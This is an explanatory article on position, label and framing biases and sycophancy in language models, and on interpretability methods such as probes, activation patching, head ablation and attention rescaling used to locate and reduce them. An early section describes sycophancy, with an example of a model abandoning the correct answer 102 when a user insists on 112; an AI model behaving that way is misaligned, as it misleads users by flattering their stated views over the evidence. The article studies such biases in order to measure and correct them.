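# Internal interventions against positional and framing bias in language models

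## Position bias, framing effects and the parts of a model that can be edited

A large language model is a program that reads a text and computes, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. People use such models to make choices, such as which of four exam answers is right, which of two essays is better, or whether a promise outweighs a larger good. The choice should depend only on the content of the options, but it also depends on which option comes first, the letter printed in front of it, the wording of the question and what the user seems to believe. Developers have tried to remove these dependences with better prompts, corrections to the output and further training. A newer approach edits the model's internal computation while it runs.

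### Four kinds of dependence

Position bias is a model's tendency to favour an item because of its position in the prompt. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical moral choice. A community group has promised a free workshop to four people and can run only one workshop this week. In option A, the group keeps its promise and serves the four people; in option B, it breaks the promise and runs a different workshop for seven. A reversed version swaps the descriptions, so the group now breaks its promise in option A. A model that ranks the promise higher should answer A to the first version and B to the second. If it answers A both times, it has recommended keeping the promise in one version and breaking it in the other.

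Label bias is a tendency to favour an option because of its label, regardless of its position or content. If the first option is labelled B and the second A, and a model still picks A more often than the content warrants, the label is influencing its choice.

A framing effect is a change in an answer caused by wording or presentation rather than substance. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive the operation" and "ten of a hundred patients die" describe the same operation, and a model that recommends it only under the first description shows the effect. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that order and wording also shift human moral judgments, and that it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models. Wording is harder to test than order because swapping two options leaves their content unchanged, while two phrasings may differ slightly in meaning.

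Sycophancy means giving in to a user's stated view or pressure when the evidence does not support it. For example, a model correctly answers that 17 times 6 is 102, the user insists that it is 112, and the model agrees. Sycophancy is the hardest of the four to distinguish from good behaviour, because changing the answer would have been correct if the user had pointed out a real mistake.

### Why the answer should stay put

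A model is invariant if its answers stay the same under changes in presentation that should not matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defines invariance to order as keeping about the same average score on a set of questions under any permutation of the options. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a model can get 70% of questions right under two different orders but get different questions right in each. A test of invariance therefore has to compare answers question by question.

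Position bias lowers a model's score on an exam, but questions about values have no correct answers to score against. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measures cultural values with pairs of options that are both legitimate, and a model's score is the share of its answers that fall on one side. A model that always takes the first option would look wholly traditional if the traditional option always came first, and perfectly balanced if it came first half the time, but neither score would reflect the model's values.

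*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) shows position bias in current models. Four models chose which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order had little effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed their pick on nearly half of the decisive pairs when the options swapped places. Showing each pair in both orders kept position out of the averages, but a pair with two conflicting answers counted as a tie, which pulled the scores toward 50%.

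Developers now use language models as judges that compare two answers and name the better one, often to rank other models. A judge biased toward the first answer gives extra wins to whichever model's answer is shown first.

### A worked example

Take the workshop question and invent some probabilities. A model sees it twice, once in each order, and gives these answers:

| Presentation | P(A) | P(B) | Probability of keeping the promise | Choice |
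|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise is A, listed first | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | keep it |
| Promise is B, listed second | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | break it |

The bias gap is the change in the probability of the same content when it moves from first place to second, here 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. An unbiased model would have a gap of zero. The chosen content also changes, which makes this item a flip. Over a set of N questions the flip rate is the share of such items. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, write it as

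$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{AB}^{(i)} \neq c_{BA}^{(i)}\right],$$

where $c_{AB}$ and $c_{BA}$ are the contents chosen in the two orders and the bracket counts 1 when they differ.

A gap in probability between the two orders does not always mean that the answer flips, as log-odds show. The log-odds of keeping the promise are ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 in the first order and ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 in the second. If the effects of content and position add, the content effect is half the sum of these numbers (0.32), and the position effect, which favours the first option, is half their difference (0.52). The answer flips because the position effect is larger than the content effect. If another question has the same position effect but a content effect of 2.2, the probability of the favoured option is 0.94 when it comes first and 0.84 when it comes second. The position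 bias is equally strong, but because the question is easier, the gap is only 0.10 and the answer does not flip.

A flip rate measures both how strongly the model favours a position and how many questions it is nearly undecided on. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises earlier work that found the same split across 41 model checkpoints and 12 benchmarks. The flip rate followed accuracy and uncertainty, while the unevenness of letter choices followed the model's estimated preference for particular labels. An intervention that lowers the flip rate may therefore have reduced the bias or only made the model more decisive.

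### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that gives "keep the promise" a probability of 0.9 in both orders has a gap of zero and never flips. On a question with a right answer, a model can be just as consistent and still be wrong both times, and this is common. Stability is only weak evidence of correctness. In four small judge models, Shaik and colleagues found that verdicts unchanged by a swap agreed with the reference answer on only 60–69% of pairs, compared with 47–51% for verdicts that flipped.

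Repeating a comparison is an even weaker check. When the same team resubmitted 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, but when they swapped the answers, between 19 and 47 verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call this combination of consistency and position bias a consistency–bias paradox. Two of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, yet the share of wins for one slot was more than ten percentage points from 50%.

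A model can also become less sensitive to one cue without becoming less sensitive to others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own scores for moral arguments. Reversing the options in ambiguous moral scenarios flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But its rate of accepting the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. When each party to a conflict told the story in turn, the rate at which the model sided with whoever was telling it barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%.

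### Letters and places move together

In the worked example the first option was always labelled A, so the push of 0.52 toward it could come from its position, its letter or both. Ordinary swaps cannot separate the two effects, however many are run. Li and colleagues kept their labels in alphabetical order throughout, so their results have the same ambiguity.

To separate the effect of place from that of the letter, one can ask the question again in both orders with the labels swapped, so that B is printed before the first option and A before the second. If the push toward the first place drops from 0.52 to 0.22, then place accounts for (0.52 + 0.22)/2 = 0.37 and the letter A for (0.52 − 0.22)/2 = 0.15, again assuming that the effects add.

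Studies disagree about which of the two biases matters more. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Didenko and colleagues, suggest that the letters matter more. Moving the letters between places changed little, whereas removing them cut an index of uneven selection on the exam benchmark MMLU from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct, although 13.7 is still high. But *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) found that three families of image-and-text models remained sensitive to order without any labels. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) put an identical dash in front of every option and asked for the full text of the answer, and the variance of accuracy across orders fell to about a third. This figure does not isolate label bias either, because the protocol changes both the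 labels and the answer format. Probably both biases exist, in proportions that differ from model to model.

An edit aimed at a model's representation of an option's position may leave its preference for the letter A unchanged.

### How large the bias is in model judges

In *Judging the Judges*, the broadest behavioural study of the older judges, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran 15 of them through more than 150,000 evaluations on two benchmarks, MT-Bench (chat questions) and DevBench (software development). They measured three quantities. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt again. Position consistency is the share of comparisons with the same winner in every order. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always favours the first answer, to 1, for one that always favours a later answer.

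The capable judges generally gave the same verdict more than 85% of the time when a prompt was repeated, so chance does not explain the order effects. Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 to 0.82, and Claude 3 Haiku fell to 0.23 on DevBench. The direction of the bias also changed between benchmarks. GPT-4 leaned slightly toward the second answer on MT-Bench and toward the first on DevBench, so a fixed correction tuned on one benchmark could make such a judge worse on the other. Prompt length had little effect. The quality gap between the answers mattered most, and inconsistent verdicts were concentrated among pairs of about equal quality, as the arithmetic of close calls predicts.

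Those judges are now old. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) measures how many more verdicts change after a swap than after plain repetition. The excess was 37 verdicts per hundred for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both from the earlier generation. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

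It is too early to call the problem solved. One of those five models, Qwen3.8-27B, changed its pick on nearly half of the decisive pairs in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*. In that test it had to reply with a single letter to a question without a right answer, whereas as a judge it compared answers of different quality and wrote a short explanation before its verdict. Either difference could explain why the results differ. Small open models, whose internals outsiders can edit, also remain heavily biased. The four that Shaik and colleagues tested flipped on 32–50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a hard benchmark.

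### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

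A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then processes each token's vector separately. To decide what to move, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ for the receiving token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ for each token $j$ that it may draw on. The attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

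where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. This is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head's attention is thus a fixed budget, and whatever one option gains the rest of the prompt loses. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result into the residual stream at token $i$.

The sum includes only $m \le i$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Tokens in the second option can therefore attend to the first option, but not the reverse. Most models also encode relative or absolute position in their queries and keys. The architecture thus makes the computation depend on order even before training adds any preference.

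After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with a stored vector for each entry in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the logits of the letters A and B, the log-odds of A against B are $z_A - z_B$. The pushes and pulls in the worked example are contributions to this difference.

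The measurement depends on which token is treated as final. Many experiments read the two logits immediately instead of letting the model write its reasoning first. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs where a judge did not open with a verdict. Swapping the order flipped the immediate reading on 89.7% of them and the verdict after generation on 47.5%. Bias figures from the first token are better read as upper bounds.

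### Where the edits act

Attention rescaling changes the weights $a_{ij}$. Suppose the final token gives 0.5 of a head's attention to the first option, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to the rest of the prompt. Multiplying the first weight by 0.6 and rescaling all the weights to sum to one gives 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The two options now receive equal attention, and their vectors are unchanged.

Head ablation acts one step later, replacing what the head writes into the residual stream with zero, an average or an unrelated value. This removes the head's contribution to the rest of the model, including any useful function it had besides carrying the bias.

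Activation steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer by replacing the vector $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength and sign. Close to the output, this adds nearly the same number to $z_A - z_B$ on every question, which can cancel a consistent bias toward A but not a bias that changes direction from one question to the next. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the layers after it can turn it into different effects on different prompts.

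Other fixes change the prompt, the output probabilities or the model's weights instead of intervening in the computation as it runs. A prompt fix might tell the model to ignore the order. Lukassen and colleagues included that instruction in every prompt, but all eight of their typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, still showed position bias. Among output fixes, order averaging combines the answers from several orders, while PriDe, a method described in *Bits or permutations?*, estimates the model's preference for each label from a few reordered samples and removes it from later predictions. A training fix changes the weights permanently. For example, *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge on preference pairs with irrelevant alterations and rewards it for consistency across modes of judging. An internal edit needs no new wording or retraining, and an operator can switch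 it off between prompts, but it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an interface seldom give.

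## How a bias is located inside a model

To remove a bias by editing a model's internals, a researcher must first find which attention heads, or which directions in the residual stream, carry it. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has 1,024 attention heads. The search can produce evidence for three different claims, which *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes. Decodability means that an observer can read the relevant information from the model's activations. Causal influence means that changing those activations changes the answer. Causal use means that the model relied on the information when it reached its own answer.

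Decodability and causal influence can each occur without causal use. A model's activations probably record which option came first simply because the model reads text in order, and a model without any position bias would record it too. A large enough steering vector can push almost any model toward the letter A, even if nothing like that vector affects its ordinary answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for decodability and causal influence in their judges but leave causal use open.

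### Matched prompts and probes

To locate a bias, researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ only in the bias cue. For position bias, the pair is the same question with its answer options in two orders. For sycophancy, it is the same question with and without the user's opinion. Any other difference between the prompts also changes the activations, and researchers may locate that difference instead of the bias. In *CogBias*, for example, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put matching instructions into both prompts of each pair because their probes would otherwise have mostly detected the presence of an instruction.

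A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$ and computes a probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. Shaik and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream just before a judge's verdict. The probes used activations from only one ordering of the answers to predict whether swapping them would flip the verdict. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, ranged from 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. A baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its logits, its choice and the lengths of the answers scored 0.06 to 0.11 lower. The probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining.

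A developer could use such a probe to choose which pairs to judge twice, but not to find what to edit in the model. Verdicts on close comparisons flip more often, so the probe may be detecting how hard a comparison is, which the baseline only partly captured.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, that a flexible probe may fit noise, and that later layers may ignore the property. Researchers can check for fitted noise by training the same probe on random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a more direct test of relevance, in which researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure whether the model's behaviour changes.

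Mukherjee and Sitaram give an example of information that a probe can read but the output does not reflect. On a benchmark that makes the worse answer look better, the verdicts of 50 judges matched human preferences only 46% of the time, even after order averaging. Probes on the same judges' activations matched those preferences 85% of the time, and 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. With shuffled labels, the match rate fell to 51%, so fitted noise does not explain the result.

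A probe's direction can also be a poor guide to where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests causal influence by moving an activation from one run to another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses a source prompt in which a linguist sees a student and a destination prompt in which an actor sees the student. Both prompts end with "the student will be seen by the", and the model must supply the next noun. The researcher runs the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs the destination prompt and replaces one vector, at one layer and token, with its counterpart from the source. If the model now answers "linguist", that vector carried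 the information about who sees the student.

A restoration score measures how far a patch moves the answer. If the log-odds of "linguist" against "actor" are 3 for the source, −3 for the destination and 1.5 after the patch, the patch has moved the log-odds by 4.5 of the 6 units between the two runs, so the score is 0.75.

Patching disturbs the model less arbitrarily than adding an invented vector does, because the inserted vector comes from a real run. But a high score does not show where the model computed the information. For example, a patch at the final token in the last layer restores almost everything because that vector already contains the answer. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes more generally that an important activation does not prove that the module producing it implements the behaviour, and that results depend on how the researcher alters the prompt and reads the output. In tests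 of position bias, swapping two options also changes the text at each position, so a patch from one order into the other can move content along with position.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. If zeroing a head shrinks the bias gap, the head contributed to the gap in that run. A null result is weak evidence that the head plays no part, because several heads may produce the bias together and later heads may compensate for the loss. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) ablated each head in turn in two image-and-text models that estimate the slant of a surface, one with 576 heads and the other with 784. No single ablation eliminated the models' tendency to anchor on particular values. Mukherjee and Sitaram reduced position bias in 41 judges by ablating small groups of heads, so ablating a group may still reduce an effect that persists after every single ablation.

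### Attribution

Testing every component separately takes many runs, whereas attribution methods estimate all the effects together. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can use direct logit attribution to calculate how much each head and MLP raises or lowers the final difference $z_A - z_B$.

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. If a head in layer 10 encodes which option came first and an MLP in layer 20 turns that into a preference for A, the method credits the MLP. Indirect effects are large in practice. Across the 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between components' direct attribution and the measured effects of ablating them. Attribution peaked at layer 30 and the measured effects at layer 18. A developer who used direct attribution to choose heads for ablation would often choose the wrong ones.

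Attribution patching includes indirect effects because it approximates patching itself. For a component whose activation is $a_{\text{clean}}$ in one run and $a_{\text{corrupt}}$ in the other, the estimated effect on an output measure $m$ is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

The last factor, the gradient, is the sensitivity of $m$ to small changes in the activation. The estimate assumes that this sensitivity stays constant between the two runs, which is often false. A refined version therefore averages the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Researchers can score either nodes (whole heads or MLPs) or edges (connections from one component's output to a particular later component). A small set of nodes or edges that reproduces a behaviour is called a circuit.

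### Numerical anchoring as a worked case

Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced it through four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each, trained further to follow requests. They took 100 estimation questions from a dataset of human anchoring studies. In one, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, placed before the question, contains the anchor. In the control prompt, a string of X's with the same number of tokens replaces it.

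The model then chooses among nine lettered values, which include the correct answer and both anchors. This format reduces the answer to one token whose logit the researchers can read, but it also affects the bias. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 2% of questions with two options and 66% with nine. To limit the effect of each option's letter and position, the researchers repeated each question with the options in several orders.

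Their output measure is $m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{anchor}}$, the lead of the correct option over the anchor's option. The anchor reduced this lead in every model, by an average of 7.1 for high anchors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.3 in the base Llama. The team also correlated $m$ with the shift in the model's average estimate across all nine values. The correlation reached 0.75 in the base Llama with high anchors but fell to 0.18 in the tuned Llama, so a circuit for $m$ there explains little of the anchoring a user would see.

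After ranking nodes and edges by attribution patching, the researchers tested the rankings with real interventions. They kept the top-ranked part of the network, the circuit $C$, at its values from the control run and gave everything else its values from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the lost lead that comes back:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(N)$ is the lead in the full control run and $m(\emptyset)$ the lead when every activation comes from the anchored run. Summarised over circuits of all sizes, the best edge method scored 0.92–0.97, the node methods 0.36–0.71 and random edges 0.25–0.33. Edges have a built-in advantage because they are finer units. Still, the result suggests that a list of "anchoring heads" would describe the mechanism badly. One head can send the anchor's influence to one later component and useful information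 to another, and ablating the head cuts both connections.

Most of the important edges run between attention heads, as do most edges in the network. But edges between heads and MLPs make up 4–5% of all edges and 18–31% of the top-ranked ones, so editing only attention would probably miss part of the pathway.

Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors are much the same. They share about two thirds of their top 5% of edges, and a circuit found with one anchor works almost as well for the other. This suggests a common mechanism for both directions. However, both anchors were compared with a control that contains no number, so some of the shared edges may respond to the presence of any number rather than to its size.

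Base and instruction-tuned models share about 65% of their top edges, but small circuits transfer unreliably between them. In the base Qwen, the model's own circuit with 5% of edges recovered 92% of the lead lost to a low anchor, while the tuned version's circuit recovered 29%. In the tuned Llama, the model's own circuit recovered 41% and the base version's recovered 17%. Transferred circuits can also overshoot, as when the base Qwen's circuit restored 186% of the lost lead in the tuned Qwen. The summary scores count any such excess as full recovery, so a high score does not guarantee that editing the same edges would remove the right amount of bias. A developer would also need to repeat the search after further training.

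### Early layers or later ones

The important edges also lie at different depths in the two families. Owusu and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen and in the earlier layers of Llama. In Llama, attribution dropped sharply after the midpoint.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* that anchoring is shallow. They used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions that had shown anchoring. In six, the model first output whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, and in the other four the prompt contained an irrelevant number. The team copied single activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Copying activations at the tokens of the anchoring hint helped only before the middle layers, and generally no more than copying those at the subject of the question.

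The studies agree on Llama, the only family that both examined internally, but the Qwen results are evidence against extending the conclusion to language models in general. A simpler explanation for why the anchor's tokens matter only in early layers is that attention copies information from them to later tokens, after which patching the original tokens has little effect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* found this pattern in its linguist sentences, where patches worked at the subject in early layers and at the final token in later ones. The fading that Huang and colleagues observed may therefore show when the number's influence moved to other tokens, rather than when it changed the answer. An edit at the anchor's tokens would have to be made in early layers, but an edit at the final token might still work in later ones.

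### Why a head's bias score can be ambiguous

A precise ranking of heads may still not show what the heads respond to. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, shows this for social bias by auditing DiffHeads, a method that finds supposed bias heads and switches them off. In this method, a model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, with and without step-by-step reasoning. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to. Each head gets one score from the unfair answers and another from the fair ones, based on how strongly its output points along a reference direction. Alam's version labels a head as biased if it ranks in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, and it identified ten such heads in each of two models.

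Answers that picked a group were usually short, and refusals were long. When Alam scored the heads by answer length instead of fairness, the new scores correlated with the fairness scores at −0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several other correlational checks suggested that the heads tracked length.

Alam overturned that reading with an experiment that asked Qwen the same questions but added instructions to answer either in detail or in one short sentence. This produced the long unfair answers and short fair ones that had been missing. Among the short answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the heads' score, while the score correlated with the fairness label at about 0.7. Across all the prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation, and the differences between prompts did not follow answer length.

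The correlation with the fairness label could arise because the heads encode unfairness or because they encode the naming of social groups. Unfairness and group-naming coincided in 59 of the 60 short answers, partly because the labelling rule identifies unfair answers by the group they name. Length and group-naming together explained 53% of the variation in the score, while length and the fairness label explained 55%. The two explanations are non-identifiable here because the procedure cannot produce observations that would distinguish them, even with more answers of the same kind.

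Switching off (ablating) the supposed bias heads did not reduce unfairness in any valid test, so the results did not support the label. Ablating one set in Llama appeared to cut the share of unfair answers by 13 percentage points, but it also made 31% of the model's outputs impossible to classify. Ablating the heads that ranked high only for fair answers turned 21 refusals into answers that picked a group and turned no such answers into refusals, which shows that the test could detect an effect. Ablating random heads from the same layers moved Qwen's share of unfair answers from 76% to between 64% and 100%, depending on the set, so a comparison with a single random set is nearly useless.

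Alam used only 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original work, and tested two small, compressed models. The failure to reduce unfairness could therefore be due to scale. The ambiguity is harder to dismiss because it follows partly from the labelling rule. Prompt pairs that differ in a single word avoid the answer-length problem, but they cannot distinguish a bias from a reaction to that word.

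A researcher can show that ablating certain heads changes an answer more than ablating many matched random sets does, while the text remains intact. This is evidence that the heads causally influence the answer, and it may be enough for a repair. Calling them bias heads requires an experiment that varies the bias while holding the rival explanation fixed. This is comparatively easy for position bias, because the researcher chooses the order and labels in advance instead of sorting answers afterwards.

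## Rescaling attention to remove position bias

A head's attention weights add up to a fixed total, so when a token gains weight because of its position, other tokens lose weight. Attention rescaling is meant to restore the lost weight. Researchers developed most of the methods in 2024, for prompts longer than a two-way choice. A typical prompt contains a question and 10 or 20 documents, one of which holds the answer. Models of that period often answered well when this document came first or last and badly when it was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against the document's position forms a U-shaped curve. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle".

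### Why attention favours some positions

The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, favours early tokens even in an untrained model. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives this for a simplified transformer with random weights. In such a model no key matches a query better than any other, so token $i$ gives itself and each earlier token an attention weight of $1/i$.

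Three tokens are enough to show the consequence. After one layer, the last token is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the positions now hold mixtures: the first contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third is a third of each. The three tokens' shares of the result are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. Further layers steepen the slope. In a long prompt and a model with $H$ layers, the influence of a token at relative position $x$ (near 0 at the start, 1 at the end) is

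$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1},$$

which is flat for one layer and grows without limit near the start for two or more.

The residual stream increases the last token's influence, because each layer adds to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. If every layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes half from attention, the shares become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the last token has the most influence and the middle one the least.

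Position encodings are a second source of position bias. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. In trained models, the match tends to weaken with distance. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated this effect from that of the mask by blocking attention between documents in Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping RoPE. They compared accuracy with and without the block and concluded that the mask generally favours documents far from where the model answers, while RoPE favours those close to it.

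Many heads also have an attention sink, usually the first token, which collects most of the weight although it carries little meaning. A common test averages the weight that a token receives from itself and all later tokens, and counts the head as having a sink if the average exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.

Finally, the layers write position into the residual stream itself, where later heads can read it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, showed this with key–value retrieval, in which the model must find the value for a given key in a long list of pairs. In layers 2 to 8 of Mistral-7B, they stopped the tokens of the right pair from attending to anything before them, which should make the pair look as if it came first. They didn't change layers 15 to 20, where the model finds the pair, but attention to the pair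 rose there, and accuracy improved. For pairs in the middle of the list, attention came close to the level for pairs at the beginning. Giving the pair the position encoding of the last place helped less, so editing the position encoding alone leaves some of the bias in place.

### Built in or learned

Chowdhury claims that the U-shaped curve exists before training. He measured how strongly a small change at each input position altered the vector at the final token. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B matched the predicted curve almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made no difference, as the theory implies, because rotating random vectors leaves them random. Pretraining added sharp local peaks, for instance at boundaries between documents, but the dip in the middle remained. The ratio of highest to lowest influence was about 100 at initialisation and about 1,000 in the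 pretrained model.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, argue instead that models learn the U-shaped curve from the kinds of retrieval they are trained to do. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama 3.2 from random weights on lists of 64 words. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last few words. Models trained to recall the whole list remembered nearly everything but started from the beginning of the list. Models trained to recall the last few words did best on the most recent ones. Both GPT-2 models produced the U when they learned the two tasks together, while Llama's accuracy stayed almost perfect throughout.

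Architecture mattered in these experiments too. A recurrent network, which reads a text one item at a time, also favoured the beginning of the list, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did not.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Chowdhury measures potential influence and Salvatore and colleagues measure recall. But the recall results limit what we can conclude from the initial curve, since the same architecture gave almost level accuracy after one kind of training and a recency effect after another. Yu and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5, a later model from the family that Chowdhury tested, is nearly perfect on long-context retrieval tests. A dip in average influence evidently does not stop a model from finding an item when a question requires it. The most likely explanation is that the mask and the residual stream create a positional bias,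 and training determines how much it affects the answers.

If the bias comes from the architecture, flattening RoPE would leave the cause in place. Chowdhury instead proposes training that puts extra weight on the middle of the prompt, but he has not tested it. An edit at run time could still compensate for the bias, but an operator would have to apply it to every prompt. If models instead learn the bias from retrieval demands, rescaling should help most on tasks that draw on the whole prompt and do little when the answer is near the end.

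If the bias is learned, we should also expect some of it to be useful. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the layers with attention sinks, the preference for the beginning disappeared, but recall of whole lists fell at every position. Recall of the last few words did not change significantly. Because they disrupted entire layers, other heads in those layers may have contributed to the drop. Still, disrupting attention at other positions caused only local losses, which points to the sink as a cause.

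Measuring a positional correction once and subtracting it from every text also requires the positional part to be much the same across texts. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) found some evidence that it is in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They slid a ten-word window over eight texts, so that each word passed through every position, and estimated how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction at every layer. In four models, the profiles correlated above 0.99 across texts, including with a text whose words they had shuffled. But the profile changed greatly with depth. The last fifth of the window held 30–40% of the contribution in early layers and nearly all of it in the final one. Part of this is unavoidable, because the model reads its prediction from the last token alone. The bias also varied with the kind of word, with words such as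 "the" and "of" counting for more when they were recent, and nouns and verbs for relatively more when they came early. A single positional correction for all content can therefore only be approximate.

### Subtracting the positional part

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, make that approximation explicit. They model the average attention per token that document $x$ receives at position $k$ as a sum:

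$$A(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\text{rel}(x)$ is the document's relevance and $\varepsilon$ is noise. To measure the bias, they put a meaningless dummy document at each position and record the attention it receives. Subtraction then leaves the calibrated attention,

$$r_k = A(x_k,k) - A(x_{\text{dummy}},k),$$

which equals the document's relevance apart from a constant and noise.

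They checked this additive model on 100 questions with 20 documents each. If relevance and position act separately, a document that gets more attention than another at one position should also get more at any other position. This held in 72% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Similarly, a position that gets more attention than another for one document should also get more for any other document, which held in 83% of cases. The differences in attention between documents at one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the differences at another. Adding relevance and position is therefore a usable description of attention, but it misses a good deal of the variation.

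The intervention then redistributes attention among the documents. Each token $i$ in document $k$ has its weight $a_{k,i}$ replaced by

$$a'_{k,i} = C\,\frac{\alpha_k}{A(x_k,k)}\,a_{k,i}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/t)}{\sum_m \exp(r_m/t)},$$

where $C$ keeps the total attention to the documents unchanged and the temperature $t$ controls how sharply the result favours the most relevant document. Hsieh and colleagues set $t$ to 0.00005 and edited every head in the last 16 of 32 layers, because edits to early layers could make the output unstable.

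In an invented example, three documents have the same length, and the second contains the answer. Attention per token is in units of 0.0001.

| Document | Observed | Dummy at that position | Calibrated | New share | New attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Second (has the answer) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 12.2 |
| Third | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.7 |

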